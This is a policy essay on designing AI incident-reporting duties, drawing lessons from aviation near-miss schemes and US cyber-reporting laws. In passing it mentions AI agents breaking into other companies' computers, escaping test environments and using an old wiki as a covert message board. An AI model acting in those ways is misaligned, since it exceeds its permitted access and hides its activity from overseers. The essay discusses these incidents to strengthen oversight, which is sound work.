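The staff are the remaining source on the hidden model. They know the test results, but the law may not protect them if they pass the results on. SB 53 requires a breach or a specific and substantial danger, and an employee may be unable to point to either if the company guards the model carefully and follows its own framework. The federal bill would require the company to have failed to respond, which would exclude a company that has taken care. An engineer who reports the results only because they think the government ought to know would be taking a personal risk.

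Congress could protect confidential reports about dangerous capabilities even if the company had done nothing wrong. Companies would object that this invites staff to hand over trade secrets whenever they feel uneasy. Congress could meet much of that objection by protecting only reports that concern a short list of capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and that go to one office with security-cleared staff. The office would still need the power to ask the company for the tests, because an employee's memory of a score can't replace the actual results.

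## What aviation and cybersecurity show about compulsion and candour

The main objection to compulsory reporting is that a company forced by law to hand over its test results may become less willing to tell officials anything else. Aviation and cybersecurity have combined compulsory and voluntary reporting for years, so their records offer some evidence on whether the objection is right.

### The dispute over near misses

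The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In an issue brief of 12 May 2026, it accepted that the law may require reports of serious incidents if it defines them precisely. It would leave near misses and other early signs of trouble to voluntary channels. It argues that companies share such information only while they trust the recipient, and will "rationally limit what they share" if speaking in one forum can trigger a legal duty in another. An overly broad duty could therefore deprive a government of warnings. It could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and a short deadline could lead companies to guess at causes they have not had time to establish.

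Business scholars made a similar case after the Hugging Face breach. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia, who thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they fear that reporting them would lead to punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. That fear has some basis, since Anthropic was off the market for 19 days in June.

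The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from a narrow duty whether or not the argument is right. Their own voluntary channel is also hard to assess. Under a March 2025 agreement, they tell one another about model flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but gives no examples or figures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the channel's use unclear. Governments are not part of the agreement, although the Forum is exploring how to share information with them.

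In September, after the summer's break-ins, GovAI reached the opposite conclusion about near misses. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that the law require companies to report them, including those in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A compromise in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but leave the reporting of near misses voluntary.

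### Three ways to be less candid

"Less willing to share" covers several kinds of behaviour, and they need different remedies.

A company may say no more than the law requires. Under California's rules, that is a few sentences, even if the company would once have spent an hour on the phone with an official. Vague rules make it easier to say little. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how American carmakers responded when the road-safety regulator's rules were unclear about which defect documents they had to hand over. The companies denied that defects existed, answered questions confusingly and said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

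A company may also pass its findings through lawyers, so that legal privilege keeps them out of court. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies that will soon have to report cyberattacks to assess each event "as part of a privileged internal investigation". Law firms give such advice for good reasons, but it can hamper repairs. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 practitioners and found that lawyers often told forensic investigators not to recommend improvements to a hacked company's defences, and restricted which employees could see the findings. The lawyers were mainly worried about lawsuits, which a company can face with or without a reporting duty.

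The most damaging response is to stop looking for problems. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, NeurIPS 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four ways companies can keep risks out of view: influencing which research takes place, controlling who sees the results, casting doubt on evidence, and avoiding acknowledging a risk at all. Influencing the research leaves the least trace, because an examiner can find a buried test result but not the result of a test that nobody ran.

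*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that when no law requires documentation, developers have an incentive to suppress records of danger, because those records could later be used to hold them accountable. A reporting duty could strengthen that incentive by adding to the consequences of each discovery, or counter it by requiring the records, depending on how severe those consequences are.

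### What silence costs

Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents has broken into another company's computers, and nobody outside knows. If it cares only about money, it reports when:

cost of reporting < chance of being caught × penalty for silence

All the figures below are invented. Reporting an incident costs the company $2 million, with $1.5 million from lawsuits and regulatory action based on the report and $0.5 million from staff time and embarrassment. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone else exposes the incident.

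| Invented case | Cost of reporting | Chance of being caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty capped at $1 million | $2 million | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | Silence |
| Cap and safe harbour | $0.5 million | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | Silence |
| Cap and better detection | $2 million | 60% | $1 million | $0.6 million | Silence |
| Cap, safe harbour and better detection | $0.5 million | 60% | $1 million | $0.6 million | Reporting |
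| Much larger penalty | $2 million | 10% | $25 million | $2.5 million | Reporting |

With a penalty cap of $1 million, like California's, better detection cannot by itself persuade the company to report. Even if the company were certain to be caught, silence would cost it $1 million and reporting $2 million. A safe harbour that removes the $1.5 million in legal costs is not enough either while the chance of being caught is only 10%. Combining the safe harbour with better detection can make reporting less expensive than silence.

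Real companies also risk losing customers, government contracts and staff if someone else exposes a cover-up. If those losses brought the total cost of exposure to $25 million, the company would report even with the cap in place, as in the last row. This may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that no American law required them to report. The risk of exposure gives little reason to expect a report when an agent tampers only with its developer's own systems.

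The company also has an earlier decision to make, which is whether to search its logs. Say a search costs $0.2 million and has a 50% chance of finding an incident, and fixing the underlying flaw is worth $1 million to the company. With no reporting duty, the search is worth:

0.5 × $1 million − $0.2 million = $0.3 million

The company therefore searches. Under the $25 million penalty, it would report whatever it found, at a cost of $2 million, so the search is worth:

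0.5 × ($1 million − $2 million) − $0.2 million = −$0.7 million

Under the larger penalty, a company that would have hidden its incidents stops looking for them instead. It breaks no reporting rule, because it never learns of anything to report. A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting to $0.5 million and makes the search worth $0.05 million, just enough to justify it.

Lawmakers could also require companies to look for problems. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. With both rules in place, a company could be penalised for failing to look, and investigators would have records to check.

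### Pilots who report themselves

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning others, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

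The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Within a year it had asked NASA to run a new one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as explaining that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

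Anyone involved in a flight can send NASA a report, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Two analysts screen it within five working days and may phone the sender with questions. NASA then removes identifying details, returns the strip of the form that carries the sender's name, and destroys the original. The returned strip proves that the person filed a report. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but imposes no fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

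- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

These terms make sense only alongside enforcement. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar and that the FAA may suspend the pilot's licence. Filing a report offers protection against that penalty. If the FAA could not punish pilots, or had no other way to catch them, they would gain nothing from the immunity.

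Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents. The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, says Congress has charged the board with investigating all civil aviation accidents and serious incidents. Operators must also report some events in which nobody is hurt. For example, an airline must notify the board if one of its aircraft strays onto a runway and another crew has to act immediately to avoid a collision.

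Compulsory accident reporting did not stop people from volunteering information about lesser events. NASA received about 400 voluntary reports a month when its system began, 8,841 a month in 2023 and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total exceeds 2.3 million. The numbers are a poor measure of candour, because air traffic has grown, electronic forms have made filing easier and some pilots file mainly for the immunity. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that any compulsion stops voluntary reporting.

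The reports have led to changes. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, roughly one for every 280 reports. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA says the system also contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. It accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

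### Compulsory near-miss reports in Denmark

The American system relies on voluntary reporting for most near misses, and the Forum would like AI companies to report voluntarily too. Denmark came closer to GovAI's proposal with a 2001 law that required controllers and pilots to report near misses and protected them from punishment if they did so within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs. The law also set penalties for anyone who breached the reporters' confidentiality.

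*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation working group, says that reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of mandatory reporting. Denmark introduced the duty to report near misses and the protection for reporters together, so the figures cannot separate their effects. They do show that such a duty can produce far more reports if it comes with credible protection. However, the reporters were individuals, and a company has more ways to avoid learning about an event than the controller who caused it.

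Protection is not always enough to attract reports. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme for American railways, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim, and some left because they thought it ineffective. The scheme had the same neutral operator and confidentiality as the aviation one, but it lacked the industry's support.

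### The close calls near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. According to FlightGlobal, the figure came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time.

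Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that the FAA had largely reviewed close encounters one by one to see whether anyone had broken a rule, so it missed the pattern. NTSB staff also found that FAA employees feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad. The American system, which protects pilots from the regulator, didn't protect FAA staff from their managers.

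In FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, NTSB chair Homendy complains that the FAA still lacked a simple definition of a close call more than a year after the crash. An AI office that received thousands of near-miss reports and checked each one only for legal breaches could fail in the same way. It would need analysts to count, for example, how often different companies' test environments turned out to have an open route to the internet.

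### Three American rules on cyberattacks

Cybersecurity offers a closer comparison in one respect, because the reporters are companies. The United States has three main rules, with very different terms.

| | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Four-day rule for listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any organisation that chooses to | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors | Companies with publicly traded shares |
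| What | Technical signs of an attack, and defences | Substantial incidents and ransom payments | Incidents that matter to investors |
| Deadline | None | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours for ransom payments | Four business days after the company judges the incident material |
| Recipient | Government and other companies | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | The public |
| Legal protection | Broad | Broad, if the company reports without a subpoena | None specific to the report |
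| Status | Expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it | Awaiting its final rule | In force since December 2023 |

The 2015 act shields companies from lawsuits over what they share. It also exempts sharing from antitrust law, keeps shared business information confidential, preserves legal privilege and overrides conflicting state laws, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026). Supporters of the law point to the volume of sharing. *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (Geltzer, 2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million threat indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. But that information went from the government to companies, so the increase is weak evidence of how frank the companies were.

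The act expired during the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the effect on sharing seemed limited. This is only weak evidence against the claim that companies share only when the law shields them, because the gap was short and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections, which it did retroactively. The act lapsed again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul has held up a long extension because he wants it to address free speech, but the House has passed one that would run through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations have asked the leaders of the House and Senate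 armed services committees to keep that extension in the final annual defence bill.

The 2022 act combines compulsion with protection more carefully. Regulators may not punish a company using information they obtained solely from its report, courts may not admit the report as evidence, and filing it does not waive legal privilege. If a company fails to report, CISA can issue a subpoena and may pass the information it obtains to prosecutors or regulators. A company therefore gets better treatment if it reports promptly than if it waits for a subpoena. The draft rule would also require companies to keep relevant records for two years, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) explains.

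Nobody yet knows whether this design makes companies more candid, because the duty has not taken effect. After the legal deadline passed, CISA missed its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under review on 11 November. CISA had received many requests to reduce the burden, clarify definitions and align the rule with other federal requirements. National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. That would be almost five years after Congress passed the law, and a similar delay in AI would span several generations of models.

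The four-day rule offers companies the least protection, since a company must disclose its incident to customers, plaintiffs and competitors all at once. It can delay disclosure only if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The four days start when the company itself decides that an incident is material. The company may not delay that decision unreasonably, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it did.

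### What studies of disclosure have measured

Before the four-day rule, *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that American companies disclosed voluntarily with ones that outsiders later exposed. Companies' market value fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders exposed a hidden attack, but by about 0.7% after a disclosed one. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks. They estimate that managers disclosed an attack once investors thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened. This fits the decision model, in which companies disclose attacks when they expect them to be exposed.

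Compulsory notices seem to have changed companies' behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim summarise, found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used that exemption even when thieves had stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The study measured harm to consumers rather than candour, but companies' use of the loophole shows how closely they follow the wording of a duty.

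Publicity can have a similar effect. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research that found fewer injuries at American mines after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. It also reports that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but that the descriptions were often generic. The duty to disclose AI risks is vaguer than the mining rule, because American securities regulators have declined to write specific rules for AI and rely on the general duty to disclose material facts. A company can satisfy that duty by warning that its AI "may" cause harm without describing the times it has.

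None of these studies measures whether companies shared less information informally once a duty took effect. The objection could therefore still be right on that point, even though the reporting duties seem to have reduced harm. A government introducing a duty for AI could find out more by recording the number and content of companies' voluntary briefings before and after the duty takes effect.

### Ten companies with something to hide

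The biggest obstacle to copying NASA's system is the small number of frontier developers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but a report that an agent had used an old German wiki as a message board would identify OpenAI. Removing the company's name would give little protection, so an AI scheme would have to limit how officials may use a report. With so few developers, each one's participation also matters more. If two of ten stayed out of a voluntary scheme, the government would learn nothing from it about a fifth of the industry.

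AI companies also have more to lose than airlines do by explaining what went wrong. A pilot who admits to misreading a chart reveals nothing useful to a rival airline, but a developer that explains how an agent escaped may have to describe an unreleased model's abilities, its training and the weaknesses of its safeguards. Wei and Heim add that competition may discourage AI companies from reporting voluntarily, and that some aviation schemes depend on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. They also fear that the close cooperation between the FAA and airlines could turn into regulatory capture if AI officials copied it.

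A closer equivalent of the aviation system would take reports from engineers. Their names would be easier to hide than a company's because there are thousands of them, and many would see a near miss before their managers decided how to classify it. But engineers mainly fear their employer, whereas pilots fear the regulator, so Congress would have to protect people who reported an ordinary mishap without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Whistleblower laws mostly do not protect such reports.

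The 2022 act is a better model than the 2015 cybersecurity act because it protects a full report about a company's own defences and allows sanctions against companies that stay silent. A company that shares a hacker's internet address under the 2015 act is usually the victim, or has learned of a threat that could affect anyone. But when an AI company's own agent breaks out, the company is the source of the problem, and the useful information is an account of its own mistakes.

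The evidence on near misses favours making some reports compulsory and leaving others voluntary. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. At that rate, the 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page in October would correspond to as many as 5,700 near misses. The real ratio for AI is unknown, but a duty to report every near miss could easily overwhelm a small office. American aviation has a short list of incidents that must be reported and leaves the rest to voluntary reporting. A list for AI could include an agent obtaining a working password that nobody gave it, or staff discovering that a supposedly sealed test had internet access. Engineers could recognise both without legal advice on whether a risk had "materially increased".

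### Leaks, lawsuits and political misuse

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system that held security plans for chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that they had taken anything, but the intrusion showed that an agency collecting cyberattack reports could itself be hacked. Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Charnock and colleagues suggest using the encrypted transfer tools that auditors already use. Officials can further reduce the damage from a theft by collecting only what they need. A near-miss report can usually explain how a test environment leaked without including the model's weights or training code.

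The risk of lawsuits justifies a safe harbour, but a broad one would let a company escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it first. The terms of NASA's system suggest limits. A company would get protection only for an inadvertent event that it reported within a few days, and would lose it if the event caused serious harm or if managers had ignored an earlier warning. It would also have to keep its logs. The protection would cover the report but not facts that others could prove independently, so a company in Hugging Face's position could still sue using its own records as evidence.

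Ezell and Bucknall list both wider legal privileges and narrower confidentiality among the possible remedies for hidden risks, though the first would protect more information from disclosure and the second would protect less. The right balance is uncertain, which is a good argument for the trial GovAI proposes. An agency could offer the safe harbour for two years, then compare a sample of companies' logs with the incidents they had reported. If many logged incidents had gone unreported, the protection would not have led to much candour.

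Political misuse is the hardest of these fears to answer. The October practices direct voluntary reports to CAISSI, the National Security Agency and CISA. None of them regulates AI models, so they are somewhat like NASA, although CISA will be able to enforce the 2022 act once its rule takes effect. But all three belong to the administration that put Anthropic's models under export controls in June, and they cannot hide which company a report came from. A law could forbid them to pass reports to officials who decide on export controls, contracts or prosecutions, and punish anyone who did, as Denmark's law punished breaches of confidentiality. It would need an exception for emergencies, since officials cannot ignore a report that an agent is still loose. A court should be able to review any use of that exception.
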